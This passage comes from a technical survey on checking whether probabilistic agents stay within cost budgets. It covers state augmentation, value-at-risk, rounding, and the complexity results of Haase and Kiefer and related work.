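| $850 | 100% | 14.5% | pause |
| $740 | 100% | 6.4% | pause |
| $630 | 10% | 5.6% | pause |
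| $320 | 0.56% | 5.1% | rent |
| $10 | 0.056% | 5.0% | rent |

The disk fills for the first time with probability 0.1, so the lowest possible probability of exceeding the budget without deletion is 0.0056%. The policy that beat "always rent" earlier achieves this minimum.

Every move in this model that leads back to *disk full* has a positive cost, so the verifier can calculate each value by substituting values from higher cost levels. If a model has zero-cost actions, the agent can move between states within the same level, and the verifier has to solve a bad-state problem for that level, on a model no bigger than the original.

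In *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking*, Hahn and Hartmanns (2016) do this with value iteration. They assume that every transition costs 0 or 1, so each level depends only on itself and its neighbour. They replace a transition of higher cost r with a chain of r transitions that cost 1 each. They compared the method with building the augmented model, using a computer with 16 GB of memory and standard protocol models whose budgets limit the number of retries, coin tosses or time units.

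| Model | Budget | States in augmented model | Time to build it | States in original model | Time, level by level | Memory, level by level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network backoff, 7 hosts | 229 | 44.7 million | 273 s | 206,000 | 6 s | 127 MB |
| Consensus, 4 processes, smaller version | 2,653 | 53.9 million | 365 s | 41,000 | 37 s | 62 MB |
| Consensus, 4 processes, larger version | 7,793 | not finished | over 30 min | 80,000 | 222 s | 85 MB |
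| Shared network channel | 3,695 | 191.1 million | 1,097 s | 96,000 | 23 s | 66 MB |

The building times don't include computing any probabilities. The program creates only the pairs that a run can reach, so the augmented models are smaller than |Q| × (B + 2), which is about 355 million for the shared channel.

Hahn and Hartmanns also tried simplifying the model beforehand by removing intermediate states until every remaining transition costs exactly 1. Each level then takes a single round of substitution. This simplification cut the shared-channel computation from 23 seconds to about 4, but it can add a huge number of transitions. On the largest version of a file-transfer protocol, the method with simplification ran out of memory, while plain level-by-level iteration needed 50 seconds and 318 MB.

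The method mostly saves memory. It still has to visit every level, so its running time grows with the budget. For the shared channel, it processed about 312 levels a second. At that speed, a budget of $1,000,000 counted in cents would take almost four days, even for a model with fewer than 100,000 states. Rounding errors also accumulate, because each level adds its own to those from the levels above it. To guarantee a total error of at most δ, the verifier can compute each of the B + 1 levels to within δ/(B + 1).

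Having spent c out of a budget of B is the same as starting with a budget of B − c, so one pass gives the answer for every budget up to B. Hahn and Hartmanns stress that a verifier can now get the whole distribution of costs in the memory it used to need for the average alone. A company can compare the results for different budgets before it settles on one. If the verifier is searching for the best policy, though, that policy may differ from one budget to another.

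The curve also shows the smallest budget that suffices with a given probability. Finding that budget is called a quantile query. Baier and colleagues had earlier answered such queries by solving a series of linear programs. Haase and Kiefer report that the experiments went well, although the worst case remains exponential. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2020) treat several costs at once in *Multi-cost Bounded Tradeoff Analysis in MDP* and turn their algorithm's intermediate results into charts for decision makers.

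### The same construction for value-at-risk

In finance, the answer to a quantile query is called the value-at-risk. The value-at-risk of a cost K at level α is the smallest x for which P(K ≤ x) ≥ α, so P(K > B) ≤ ε exactly when the value-at-risk at level 1 − ε is at most B. The server agent's value-at-risk at the 99.9% level is $630 under "always rent" and $2,130 under "always pause".

In *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, Xia and Pan (2025) look for the policy with the best value-at-risk. In their main setting, the agent collects rewards over a fixed number of steps, T, and a high value-at-risk is good. They add the "remaining goal", a target minus the rewards so far, to the state. In this augmented model, a run scores 1 if the remaining goal is zero or more at the end, meaning that the total reward did not exceed the target, and 0 otherwise. The average score is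 therefore the probability of not exceeding the target, and ordinary dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step, finds the policy that minimizes it. That policy never needs to randomize, but it does need to know the rewards so far.

This works for one target at a time, and the best target isn't known in advance. Xia and Pan start with any policy, compute its value-at-risk, and use that as the target. If some policy does better against the target, they switch to it and repeat. They prove that the loop ends at an optimal policy after finitely many rounds. They also give a version for minimizing costs.

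The same loop works for the server agent, even though its runs have no fixed length. With deletion excluded again, the loop starts from "always rent", whose value-at-risk at 99.9% is $630. To improve on it, a policy must keep the total below $630 in at least 99.9% of runs. Renting once and then pausing does so in 99.94% of runs, and its value-at-risk is $540. In the next round, no policy keeps the total below $540 in more than 99.86% of runs, so the loop stops. The agent therefore rents once to minimize value-at-risk, but twice to minimize the chance of exceeding $1,000.

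Xia and Pan allow rewards to be any real numbers, so the rewards may not be multiples of a common unit. The number of possible totals can then grow exponentially with T. If each step's reward is one of two amounts and no two combinations add up to the same total, 30 steps produce more than a billion totals. For this reason, Xia and Pan call trying every target computationally intractable. Their loop tries far fewer targets, but in each round it still computes the probability of every possible total under the current policy.

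## How the encoding of numbers changes the difficulty

The augmented model has |Q| × (B + 2) states. Complexity theory measures running time relative to the length of the input, so this number can be polynomial or exponential depending on how the budget B is written.

Binary encoding writes a number in digits, so 13 becomes 1101, and the length grows with the logarithm of the value. Unary encoding writes one mark for each unit, so 13 takes thirteen marks. (Ordinary decimal digits behave like binary ones. They are about 3.3 times shorter, which makes no difference here.)

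Suppose a company wants to keep the total damage an agent does below one billion dollars, counted in cents. Writing that budget of 10¹¹ cents takes 37 binary digits, but the counter needs about 10¹¹ values, so a model with 1,000 listed states grows to about 10¹⁴ states. Storing one eight-byte probability for each state would take 800 terabytes. Hahn and Hartmanns' level-by-level method needs far less memory, but it would run for about ten years at the 312 levels a second it processed on the shared channel.

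In unary, the budget alone takes up 10¹¹ symbols, so the augmented model is only about 1,000 times as long as the input, and the same algorithm counts as polynomial. It still has to process 10¹⁴ states, so its running time doesn't change. In binary, each extra digit in the budget doubles the size of the model, so the algorithm is exponential.

Theorists use unary encoding to test where a problem's difficulty comes from, even though nobody writes budgets in unary. If a problem is easy in unary and hard in binary, the difficulty comes from large numbers, and making the numbers smaller will help.

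### Pseudo-polynomial time and strong hardness

Pseudo-polynomial time, which is polynomial in the values of the numbers in the input, is the same as polynomial time under unary encoding.

A standard example is splitting 50 bills, each for a whole number of dollars up to 100, into two piles with equal totals. There are about 10¹⁵ ways to divide them, but a program can go through the bills one at a time and list only the totals the first pile could have so far, which never number more than 5,001. If the amounts have 15 digits each, nearly every division can give a different total, so the list can become almost as long as a list of all the divisions. State augmentation uses the same method, keeping one entry for all runs that reach the same state with the same total.

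A problem is strongly NP-hard if it stays NP-hard even when all the numbers in the input are small. Unless P = NP, such a problem has no pseudo-polynomial algorithm, so making the numbers smaller by counting in larger units won't make it tractable.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, found both kinds of hardness in one problem, which is to decide whether some policy, over a fixed number of steps, earns a total reward with mean at least λ and variance at most v. The problem is NP-hard if the policy can use the running total of rewards. If the policy can use only the current state and the time, the problem is strongly NP-hard, even when every reward is 1, 0 or −1. Hiding the running total from the agent therefore makes its policy worse and also harder to design.

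The table puts these results next to those of Haase and Kiefer for budgets. All of it concerns models that list their states.

| Requirement | Unary costs and budget | Binary costs and budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad state, fixed policy or choice of policy | polynomial | polynomial |
| Budget, fixed policy, no loops | polynomial | PP-complete |
| Budget, fixed policy, loops | polynomial | PP-hard, in PSPACE |
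| Budget, choice of policy, no loops | polynomial | PSPACE-complete |
| Budget, choice of policy, loops | polynomial | EXP-complete for combined limits; for a single limit, PSPACE-hard and in EXP |
| Variance, choice of policy that sees the total | polynomial if the average is fixed in advance; no exact method found in general | NP-hard |
| Variance, choice of policy that doesn't see the total | NP-hard | NP-hard |

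The bad-state row is the same in both columns because there is no counter, and long probabilities add no states.

Haase and Kiefer proved EXP-completeness for requirements that can combine several limits, such as a total of exactly T. They left open whether the problem is equally hard with a single budget.

### When the counter stays small

The size of the augmented model depends on how many different totals a run can produce, and the number of digits in B gives only a worst case. McMahan and Zhu (2023) call this number of totals the cost diversity in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, which studies agents that must stay within their budget at all times with probability 1. They build the augmented model forwards from a total of zero, adding only the totals an agent can reach without risking a violation, and planning time grows in proportion to the cost diversity.

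The diversity is small in several common cases:

- **Every step costs 0 or 1.** After T steps the total is between 0 and T. An agent that sends at most one email per step needs only 201 counter values for 200 steps, even if its budget is a billion emails.
- **There are few different prices.** The total depends only on how often the agent has paid each price. With three possible non-zero prices and 100 steps, there are at most 176,851 totals, however many digits the prices have. If every price is a multiple of $250 million, only five totals fit within the billion-dollar budget.
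- **All costs are multiples of a large unit.** Counting the server agent's costs in units of $10 cut the counter from 1,002 values to 102 without any loss of accuracy.

Diversity can also grow exponentially with the number of steps. In McMahan and Zhu's experiments, each step offered an optional action with its own random cost between 0 and 1, so almost every set of choices had a different total cost. Their exact method took around a minute for just 15 steps.

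The paper proves that costs with k bits of precision can add up to at most H · 2ᵏ⁺¹ different totals over H steps. Because real computers use a fixed precision, it concludes that its algorithms run in polynomial time on any real system. This is correct, but for 37-bit costs the constant 2ᵏ⁺¹ is about 275 billion. The paper acknowledges that the method can require a prohibitive amount of computation when k is large.

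### Rounding the costs

When the costs have no convenient common unit, the verifier can round them. In units of one million dollars, the billion-dollar budget needs only about 1,000 counter values. The model with 1,000 listed states then grows to about a million states, which ordinary verification tools can handle.

Suppose the verifier rounds every cost up to the next whole million. This overstates each cost by less than $1 million, so over 100 steps it overstates the total by at most $100 million. Write K↑ for the rounded total. Then

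P(K > B) ≤ P(K↑ > B) ≤ P(K > B − $100 million).

The first inequality makes the method safe because the rounded total is never below the true one. Every run that exceeds the budget in the original model also exceeds it in the rounded model, so if the rounded model meets the requirement, the original does too. The second inequality limits false alarms to runs whose true total is within $100 million of the budget.

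Rounding the costs also works for a check over every policy. The part lost in rounding has no effect on what happens next, so an agent that sees the exact costs can use that part only as a source of random numbers, as Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out in their own rounding argument.

If the rounded model fails the requirement, the original may still meet it. The verifier can then round every cost down instead, which gives a lower bound on the true probability, or try a smaller unit. For the server agent under "always rent", units of $100 give these results:

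| Rounding | Total after N full disks | First exceeds $1,000 at | P(K > $1,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 100 + 400N | N = 3 | 0.1% |
| None | 10 + 310N | N = 4 | 0.01% |
| Down | 300N | N = 4 | 0.01% |

The upper bound is ten times the true value. Rounding limits the error in dollars but doesn't guarantee a small error in probability. The exact probability can also jump tenfold when the threshold changes by $1. For example, "always rent" costs more than $940 in 0.01% of runs and more than $939 in 0.1%.

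To keep the error over T steps within a fraction δ of the budget B, the verifier can count cost in units of δB/T. The counter then has about T/δ values, however large the budget is. Over 100 steps, keeping the error within 10% takes about 1,000 values, and keeping it within 1% takes about 10,000.

Rounding is a bigger problem in long runs because the errors add up. If each cost is rounded up to a multiple of $1 million, an agent that takes 1,001 steps at one cent each exceeds the billion-dollar budget in the model after spending only $10.01. Keeping the total rounding error within 10% of the budget over a million steps requires a counter with about ten million values.

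McMahan and Zhu round costs down because they want a policy that performs at least as well as the best one that stays within the budget. With a rounding unit of ℓ and H steps, the resulting policy may exceed the budget by up to Hℓ. If no excess is acceptable, they first lower the budget by Hℓ. The agent then stays within the real budget but may perform much worse, since a slightly smaller budget can rule out a very valuable action. With rounding, their method handled 100 steps in two seconds while allowing a 10% overrun. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) describes the same trade-off for a related method, in which coarser rounding shrinks the augmented model and weakens the guarantee.

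### Limits on time

A company may require that an agent rarely reach a bad state within N steps. Limiting the number of steps makes sense for an agent that runs indefinitely, because even if each step has only a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, a catastrophe is certain eventually. The chance that it happens within the first million steps is only about 0.1%.

A time limit behaves like a budget in which every step costs 1, and it has the same encoding problem. A limit of a million steps can be written in 20 binary digits, but the obvious method takes a million rounds of value iteration.

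Sometimes the verifier can drop the limit. The probability of ever reaching a bad state is the probability of reaching it within k steps plus that of reaching it later, a split that *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) uses to bound the error of value iteration. The probability without the limit is therefore always an upper bound on the probability with it, and the bound is tight if runs end quickly. In the four-state chain under "always proceed", the probability that the agent is still going after 50 steps is about 4 in 100 million, so a limit of a million steps makes almost no difference.

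*Strategy complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision processes and simple stochastic games* (Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen, 2012) uses a general bound for models with n states in which every random transition is a fair coin toss. A limit of more than 2 · log₂(1/ε) · 2ⁿ steps changes the best achievable probability by less than ε, compared with having no limit. For 20 states and ε = 0.1%, that is about 21 million steps. For 1,000 states, the number of steps has over 300 digits, so the bound is not useful in practice.

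When the limit matters and the policy is fixed, repeated squaring shortens the calculation. Let M be the matrix of transition probabilities, with the bad states made permanent. The entries of M² are the two-step probabilities, squaring again gives M⁴, and so on. For a million steps, 19 squarings and six further multiplications replace the million rounds.

Exact squaring, however, doubles the number of decimal places, so probabilities with two places have about a million after 19 squarings. Software therefore rounds at each step. The error roughly doubles with each squaring, so about six extra digits, plus a few more for a large chain, are enough. This gives a good approximation in polynomial time, which is enough to tell whether the true probability is above or below ε unless the two are extremely close.

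Repeated squaring doesn't work when the agent has a choice of actions, because the best action can depend on how many steps are left. In an example from Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen, one action reaches the target for certain in three steps, and another reaches it in two steps with probability 1/2. The first is better when three or more steps are left, but only the second can reach the target when exactly two are left. The pattern can be far more complicated, as in their models with n states where every optimal policy goes through a cycle of actions whose length grows at least exponentially in √(n log n).

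*On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) proves that it is EXP-complete to decide, given a listed MDP, a number of steps H written in binary and one action, whether an optimal policy can start with that action. No polynomial-time algorithm for this problem therefore exists. The result holds whether "optimal" means the highest expected reward over H steps or the highest probability of reaching a target within H steps. When H is no larger than a polynomial in the size of the model, the problem is in P, as Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987.

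The theorem is about the first action, whereas a safety requirement compares a probability with a threshold. Balaji and colleagues leave open how hard it is to decide whether some policy achieves a given expected reward in H steps. They note that the special case of deciding whether some policy reaches the target within H steps with probability 1 can be solved in polynomial time.

A large counter is easier to handle when the policy is fixed and simple. For example, the server agent that rents twice and then pauses changes its behaviour at only one spending level. *Taming Infinity one Chunk at a Time* (2025) studies policies that divide the counter's range into a few intervals and behave the same way throughout each one. For a counter that moves by at most 1 per step, it compresses the chain to at most 2 · |I| · |Q| · log₂(r) states, where |I| is the number of intervals, |Q| the number of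 listed states and r the largest counter value. With two intervals, 1,000 listed states and r = 10¹¹, that is about 146,000 states instead of 10¹⁴. But the probabilities in the compressed chain can be very long numbers, so the method runs in polynomial time only if each arithmetic operation counts as one step regardless of the numbers' length.

### Agents described by many variables

In practice, nobody lists the states of a real agent. Dantas and colleagues describe the state of an LLM agent as its task state, memory and history of tool calls, labelled with facts such as whether the user is authenticated, whether personal data is exposed and whether the budget is exceeded. With n independent yes-or-no facts there are 2ⁿ states, so even the bad-state computation is exponential in the length of the description.

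*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk) compares the two ways of describing a model. Its toy example is building a sand castle, with one variable for whether there is a moat and another for whether there is a castle. An attempt to build the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 otherwise. Small decision trees specify how each action changes each variable, so the description can stay short even though the number of states doubles with each new variable.

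For models described this way, deciding whether a given plan reaches its goal with more than a given probability is PP-complete if the plan has no loops and PSPACE-complete if it has loops. Deciding whether a good enough plan exists is PSPACE-complete if the plan may take only polynomially many steps, and EXP-complete without that limit. These last two results allow plans too long to write down. The classes are almost the same as those for budgets written in binary on listed models.

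Checking a budget is similar in difficulty to checking for a bad state because a binary counter only adds yes-or-no variables, one for each digit. Ten variables are enough for 1,000 states, and 37 more hold the running total in cents. If an agent's description already has 200 variables, a budget brings it to 237. The bad-state problem was already exponential, so for such an agent the budget doesn't turn an easy problem into a hard one.

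Verifiers often work with a small abstraction, though, in which each state stands for many real situations. The counter can then easily make up most of the model. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues measured the running time of their ProbGuard monitor for household agents on chains of up to 32 abstract states. They also applied their method to a self-driving system, which doesn't use an LLM. One traffic rule gives the car ten seconds to stop at a yellow light, counted in tenths of a second. Three yes-or-no facts describe the situation, so there are at most 8 abstract states, but the monitor that counts down the time has 103 states.

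The household example from Wang, Poskitt and colleagues avoids a counter. The agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, and the chain records only whether the time is up. An agent that has been away for one minute is therefore in the same state as one away for nine, and gets the same estimated risk. They warn that an abstraction that leaves out relevant history can bias the estimates, and that their statistical guarantees don't cover this error.

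Rounding keeps the counter but makes it coarser. A chain with 32 abstract states and a billion-dollar budget has about 3.2 trillion states when the verifier counts in cents, and 32,064 when it counts in millions of dollars.

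## Why the tail of an accumulated cost is hard to compute

State augmentation takes exponential time when the costs and the budget have many digits. That alone doesn't make budgets hard to check, since a faster algorithm might not need the counter, much as repeated squaring avoids computing every step up to a long time limit. But in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, Haase and Kiefer give strong evidence that no exact algorithm can check a budget in polynomial time, and they prove it for one version of the problem.

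The cost problem is to decide whether some policy meets a requirement on the total cost K with probability at least τ. Its input is a listed model with costs in binary, the requirement, and τ. The requirement can be a single limit, K ≤ B, or a Boolean combination of limits joined by "and", "or" and "not". For example, "K is exactly T" can be written as "K ≤ T and not K ≤ T − 1".

### Four possible charges

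Suppose an agent with a fixed policy does four jobs in a row. Each job has a 50% chance of causing a charge, and the possible charges are $3, $5, $6 and $7. The budget is $10. The model is a chain of five states with no loops.

There are 2⁴ = 16 equally likely outcomes, one for each subset of the charges. To find the probability of staying within budget, we count the subsets that add up to at most 10:

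| Number of charges | Totals within the budget | Subsets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1 |
| One | 3, 5, 6, 7 | 4 |
| Two | 3 + 5 = 8, 3 + 6 = 9, 3 + 7 = 10 | 3 |
| Three or four | none | 0 |

That makes 8 subsets out of 16, so P(K ≤ 10) = 1/2. The average cost is much easier to compute because you don't have to list the subsets. It is half the sum of the charges, or $10.50.

With n jobs there are 2ⁿ subsets, and the probability that the total charge K is at most B is the number of subsets whose charges add up to at most B, divided by 2ⁿ. Sixty jobs have more than 10¹⁸ subsets. If every charge is a whole number of dollars below 10, a counter that tracks the running total needs at most 541 values. If the charges have 20 digits each, nearly every subset can have a different total, so the counter may need almost as many values as there are subsets.

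The jobs don't influence each other and the agent makes no decisions, so all of the difficulty comes from adding up independent random amounts. The same problem comes up in computer networks, where an engineer may want to know whether a message that crosses n links, each with a random delay, arrives on time with probability at least τ. Haase and Kiefer (2015) prove in *The Complexity of the Kth Largest Subset Problem and Related Problems* that deciding this is PP-complete too.

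### Why this counting is PP-complete

For a fixed policy without loops, the coin-flipping program that PP requires simulates one run of the agent, adds up the costs, and outputs "yes" if the total is within the budget. The simulation is short because a run without loops visits each state at most once.

For τ = 1/2, a majority vote over the program's possible runs determines whether the agent stays within budget at least half the time. For τ = 0.999, the program simulates the agent with probability 1/1.998, or about 50.05%, and otherwise outputs "no". It outputs "yes" at least half the time if and only if the agent stays within budget at least 99.9% of the time.

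A strict threshold doesn't make the problem easier, either. If a new step before the four jobs ends the run at no cost with probability 0.998, and half of the 16 subsets are within budget, the agent stays within budget with probability 0.998 + 0.002 · 1/2 = 0.999. To decide whether the agent meets a 99.9% requirement, a verifier still has to find out whether at least half of the subsets are within budget.

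PP-hardness takes more work. The standard PP-complete problem asks whether most of the possible true-or-false assignments to a formula's variables make the formula true. To reduce it to a budget question, one has to store a formula in a list of costs, and this is where long numbers come in. Take three variables a, b and c, and the formula "exactly one of them is true". Give each variable two numbers:

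| | a | b | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 1001 | 101 | 11 |
| False | 1000 | 100 | 10 |

Three subsets of these six numbers add up to 1111 (one is 1001 + 100 + 10), and they match the three assignments that make the formula true. No column of digits can add up to more than 3, so nothing carries over. Because the first three digits of the target are 1s, the subset must contain exactly one number for each variable. The last digit counts the true variables, so exactly one variable must be true. Larger formulas need more columns, so the numbers must get longer as the formula grows.

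The budget question is about totals of at most B, not totals of exactly T. The Haase and Kiefer paper on subsets uses subtraction to count the subsets that total exactly T, taking the number that total at most T and subtracting the number that total at most T − 1. With charges of $3, $5, $6 and $7, 8 subsets cost at most $10 and 7 cost at most $9, so exactly one costs $10 (the $3 and the $7). If each answer is only a yes or no about whether a count reaches a threshold, a binary search over thresholds finds the count after a modest number of questions. A fast algorithm for budgets would therefore also give a fast way to count the assignments that make a formula true.

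### What Toda's theorem adds

PP contains NP, so the problem is at least NP-hard, but its PP-hardness is much stronger evidence that it is intractable. By Toda's theorem, a polynomial-time program that can call a solver for a PP-complete problem can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. This hierarchy is a tower of classes above NP whose problems have the form "is there an x such that for every y there is a z such that...", with any fixed number of alternations. A solver for the budget problem would be enough to solve them all this way, even if it handled only single limits and fixed policies without loops.

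If the budget problem were in NP, the whole hierarchy would collapse to a class just above NP, which most complexity theorists think does not happen. This matters in practice because NP is the class of problems with short proofs that are quick to check. In the bad-state formulation, a supplier can give a reviewer a list of values x(s), and the reviewer can verify the bound with a few inequalities. With a budget, a supplier may have used years of computing time to establish that its agent stays within the limit in 99.9% of runs, but there is probably no general way to turn that work into a short proof for the reviewer.

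Related problems are also hard. *Probabilistic causes in Markov chains* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) studies monitors that may raise an alarm once the probability of an error has reached a set level. Alarm rules differ in cost, measured in time or energy. The rule with the lowest average cost over all runs can be found in polynomial time. But if runs that end safely are assigned zero cost, finding the lowest-cost rule is PP-hard, by reduction from the loop-free budget problem.

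### How a loop can multiply

If the chain has loops, a run can be extremely long and still stay within budget. An agent that spends one cent per step can take 10¹¹ steps before it spends a billion dollars. A simulation then no longer finishes in polynomial time, so the argument for membership in PP fails.

The simulation still needs very little memory, since it stores only the current state and the running total. Haase and Kiefer combine this with an older theorem that polynomial memory is enough to determine the majority answer of a randomized program that itself uses polynomial memory. The budget problem for a fixed policy with loops is therefore in PSPACE.

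They also prove that it is at least as hard as PosSLP ("positive straight-line program"), the problem of deciding whether the output of an arithmetic circuit is positive. The circuit starts from 0 and 1, and each gate adds, subtracts or multiplies two earlier results. A straight-line program is such a circuit written as a list of instructions.

Finding the sign of a whole number can be difficult when a circuit computes the number, because even short circuits can produce enormous numbers. Computing 1 + 1 = 2 and then squaring the result 40 times takes 41 instructions and produces a number with more than a trillion binary digits. If a circuit subtracts one number of this size from another, the sign of the result may depend on digits far beyond the leading ones. A program can test whether two such numbers are equal by comparing their remainders after division by random primes, but remainders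 don't directly show which number is larger. *PosSLP and Sum of Squares* (2024) connects the problem to a basic task in numerical computing, finding the first k significant digits of a program's output.

Haase and Kiefer turn a circuit into a Markov chain by representing each number in the circuit as a count of runs through the chain. For example, parts of the chain with 2 and 3 possible runs through them represent the numbers 2 and 3.

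- **Addition becomes branching.** If the run enters one part or the other, there are 2 + 3 = 5 ways through.
- **Multiplication becomes sequence.** If the run goes through one part and then the other, there are 2 · 3 = 6 ways through.

To square a number, the run goes through the same part of the chain twice, which creates a loop. Without loops, the chain would need a separate copy of that part for each use, so forty successive squarings would take about a trillion copies of the smallest part.

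A run could go round a loop any number of times, so the costs are used to check that it went through each part as often as the circuit requires. They are long numbers, chosen so that the total T determines how often the run used each kind of transition. Every run with total cost T has the same tiny probability 1/m, so P(K = T) is the circuit's output divided by m.

To compare two circuits, the construction starts with a coin toss that leads into the chain for one circuit or the other. A large extra cost on one of the two branches keeps their total costs from overlapping. The final requirement is a Boolean combination of a small, fixed number of limits. For a single limit, the proven lower bound is PP-hardness, which carries over from chains without loops.

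PosSLP-hardness by itself is weak evidence that the problem is hard, because nobody had a nontrivial lower bound for PosSLP when Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey considered the question in *Efficient Quantile Computation in Markov Chains via Counting Problems for Parikh Images* (2016). PP-hardness is the better reason to expect that no fast algorithm exists. PosSLP-hardness mainly shows that loops add a different kind of difficulty, that of comparing numbers too long to write down.

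The same difficulty arises with the compressed chains in *Taming Infinity one Chunk at a Time*. When the counter is bounded, an algorithm can check them in polynomial time, provided it has an oracle for PosSLP.

### Counting runs in bulk

The 2015 paper left a gap for fixed policies with loops, where the problem was known to be at least as hard as PP and PosSLP and at most as hard as PSPACE. In 2017, Haase and Kiefer, joined by Markus Lohrey, narrowed this gap in *Computing Quantiles in Markov Chains with Multi-Dimensional Costs* by placing the problem in the counting hierarchy.

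The first level of the counting hierarchy is PP. The second level contains the problems that a PP program can solve if it can get the answer to any PP problem in one step, and each further level is built from the previous one in the same way. The whole hierarchy lies inside PSPACE. If the budget problem for fixed policies were PSPACE-hard, the hierarchy would equal PSPACE, which most researchers doubt.

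The cost and probability of a run depend only on how often it uses each transition, so the proof groups together runs with the same transition counts. For example, suppose an agent goes round a loop 30 times and pays $3 on 20 of the rounds and $5 on the other 10. It can do so in 30,045,015 different orders, but they all cost $110 and have the same probability, so there is no need to examine them separately.

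In a chain with many states, the transitions can occur only in some orders, because each one has to start where the last one ended. The BEST theorem from graph theory gives the number of possible orders as a determinant multiplied by some factorials. When a run uses a transition 2¹⁰⁰ times, the formula contains factorials of numbers of about that size. These factorials are too large to write out, but computing any single digit of them and comparing the results are both problems in the counting hierarchy. Haase and colleagues built a prototype on this idea that outperformed PRISM, a leading probabilistic verification program, on some of their test models.

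In 2015, the best bound Haase and Kiefer could cite for PosSLP was the fourth level of the counting hierarchy. In October 2026, *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* lowered it to the second level.

The new paper proves the same bound for a related problem, in which a short circuit describes a polynomial and the question is the sign of one of its coefficients. This appears to cover budgets for fixed policies as well. Multiply out

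(1 + x³)(1 + x⁵)(1 + x⁶)(1 + x⁷),

and the coefficient of xᶜ is the number of subsets of the four charges that cost exactly c. Multiply the result by 1 + x + x² + … + x¹⁰, and the coefficient of x¹⁰ becomes the number of subsets that cost at most 10, which is 8.

A chain with loops has a similar polynomial. To construct it, one first removes zero-cost steps so that the budget limits the number of steps. One then multiplies each entry of the transition matrix by x to the power of that transition's cost, and raises the matrix to a high enough power by repeated squaring. Once the fractions are cleared and the threshold is subtracted, the sign of one coefficient determines the answer to the budget question. If this is right, the budget problem for a fixed policy with loops is at most one complexity level above the same problem without loops. Its exact complexity class still seems to be open.

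### A game against chance

The discussion so far assumes that the agent makes no decisions. When it does, the problem is to determine whether some policy stays within budget with probability at least τ, which is even harder.

Without loops, the problem is in PSPACE. To find the best probability from state q with accumulated cost c, a program recursively computes the best probability from each possible next state and total, takes the weighted average for each action, and picks the action with the best average. It may have to explore exponentially many situations, but it explores them one at a time, so it only has to store the path to the current one, which is never longer than the number of states.

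Haase and Kiefer prove PSPACE-hardness using a game about sums. Two players go through a list of numbers and take turns deciding whether to add the next number to a running total. One player wants the final total to equal T, and the other wants to prevent this. Deciding who can force a win is PSPACE-complete.

Now suppose the agent is the first player and coin flips replace the opponent. The agent chooses whether to add 4 to the total, a coin flip determines whether 7 is added, and the agent then chooses whether to add another 7. The target is exactly 11. The agent can always reach it by adding the 4, then adding its own 7 only if the first 7 was not added. If the agent's last number were 6, no policy could reach 11 every time.

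Because the agent has to succeed with probability 1, random coin flips are no easier to handle than a clever opponent's choices. Every sequence of flips has some probability of happening, including the one a perfect opponent would pick. In a long game, the agent needs a plan for each of exponentially many sequences.

This handles the requirement K = T, which combines two limits. A single limit K ≤ B creates a problem for the proof, since an agent that only wants to stay under B can refuse every number. The authors therefore change the model so that the agent has a reason to spend:

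1. Each time the agent incurs a cost k, the run ends immediately with probability k/M, where M is a very large number.
2. If the run reaches the last state, it incurs a final cost that is certain to exceed the budget.

The agent can now stay within budget only if the run ends early, while the total is still at most B. With B = 11 and M = 1,000,000, an agent that spends 4 has about a 4-in-a-million chance of this, and an agent that spends 11 has about an 11-in-a-million chance. The best policy is to spend as much as possible without going over, so the agent aims for exactly B. (The real proof needs some care with rounding, and a fixed extra cost in every round.)

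Nobody would deploy an agent like this, but the example shows that checking even a very simple budget requirement can be PSPACE-complete.

The best choice can depend on the running total, as in the example with a budget of 5. If the current state were always enough to make the best choice, one could guess a policy and check it with a PP computation. Given the result, this would make PSPACE equal to a class that theorists believe is smaller. So unless that belief is wrong, no method can remove the running total from the agent's decisions in every case.

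### Choices and loops together

With both choices and loops, the cost problem is EXP-complete. The proof starts from countdown games, in which two players move along the edges of a graph. Each edge adds a positive whole number to a counter, and the first player wins if the counter reaches exactly T. Because T is written in binary, a game on a small graph can last for exponentially many moves.

Haase and Kiefer again replace the second player with chance. *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem* (2022) restates the resulting question as whether some policy makes the total cost exactly T with probability 1, and uses it to prove a hardness result about variance.

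The same proof covers a more natural requirement than spending exactly $1,000. Suppose each step has a cost and a utility, such as the number of customer requests it resolves. Deciding whether some policy is certain to gain a utility of at least U at a cost of at most C is also EXP-complete. For example, a company might ask an agent to resolve at least 500 requests for at most $1,000.

An exact target for the total cost can be harder to check than an upper limit, even when every step costs 1. Balaji and colleagues point out that deciding whether some policy is certain to reach a state within H steps takes polynomial time, but deciding whether some policy is certain to be there after exactly H steps is PSPACE-complete.

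### Asking about every policy

A company that doesn't trust its agent wants to know whether every policy stays within budget with probability at least τ. Haase and Kiefer call this the universal cost problem and prove that it is also PSPACE-complete without loops and EXP-complete with them.

For combined limits, the proof is short. If not every policy meets the requirement often enough, some policy breaks it too often, and the negation of a Boolean combination of limits is also a Boolean combination of limits. This argument doesn't quite work for a single limit, because the opposite of K ≤ B is K > B, which is a different kind of limit. An adaptation of the game above shows that the problem is PSPACE-hard for a single limit too. In one special case, finding the smallest budget that no policy can ever exceed, if one exists, takes only polynomial time.

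In the table, the two rows with choices hold both for "some policy" and for "every policy".

| Model | Single limit K ≤ B | Combined limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed policy, no loops | PP-complete | PP-complete |
| Fixed policy, loops | PP-hard, in the counting hierarchy | PP-hard and PosSLP-hard, in the counting hierarchy |
| Choices, no loops | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Choices, loops | PSPACE-hard, in EXP | EXP-complete |

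### What depends on unproved conjectures

Only the bottom right entry of the table, EXP-completeness, rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for certain.

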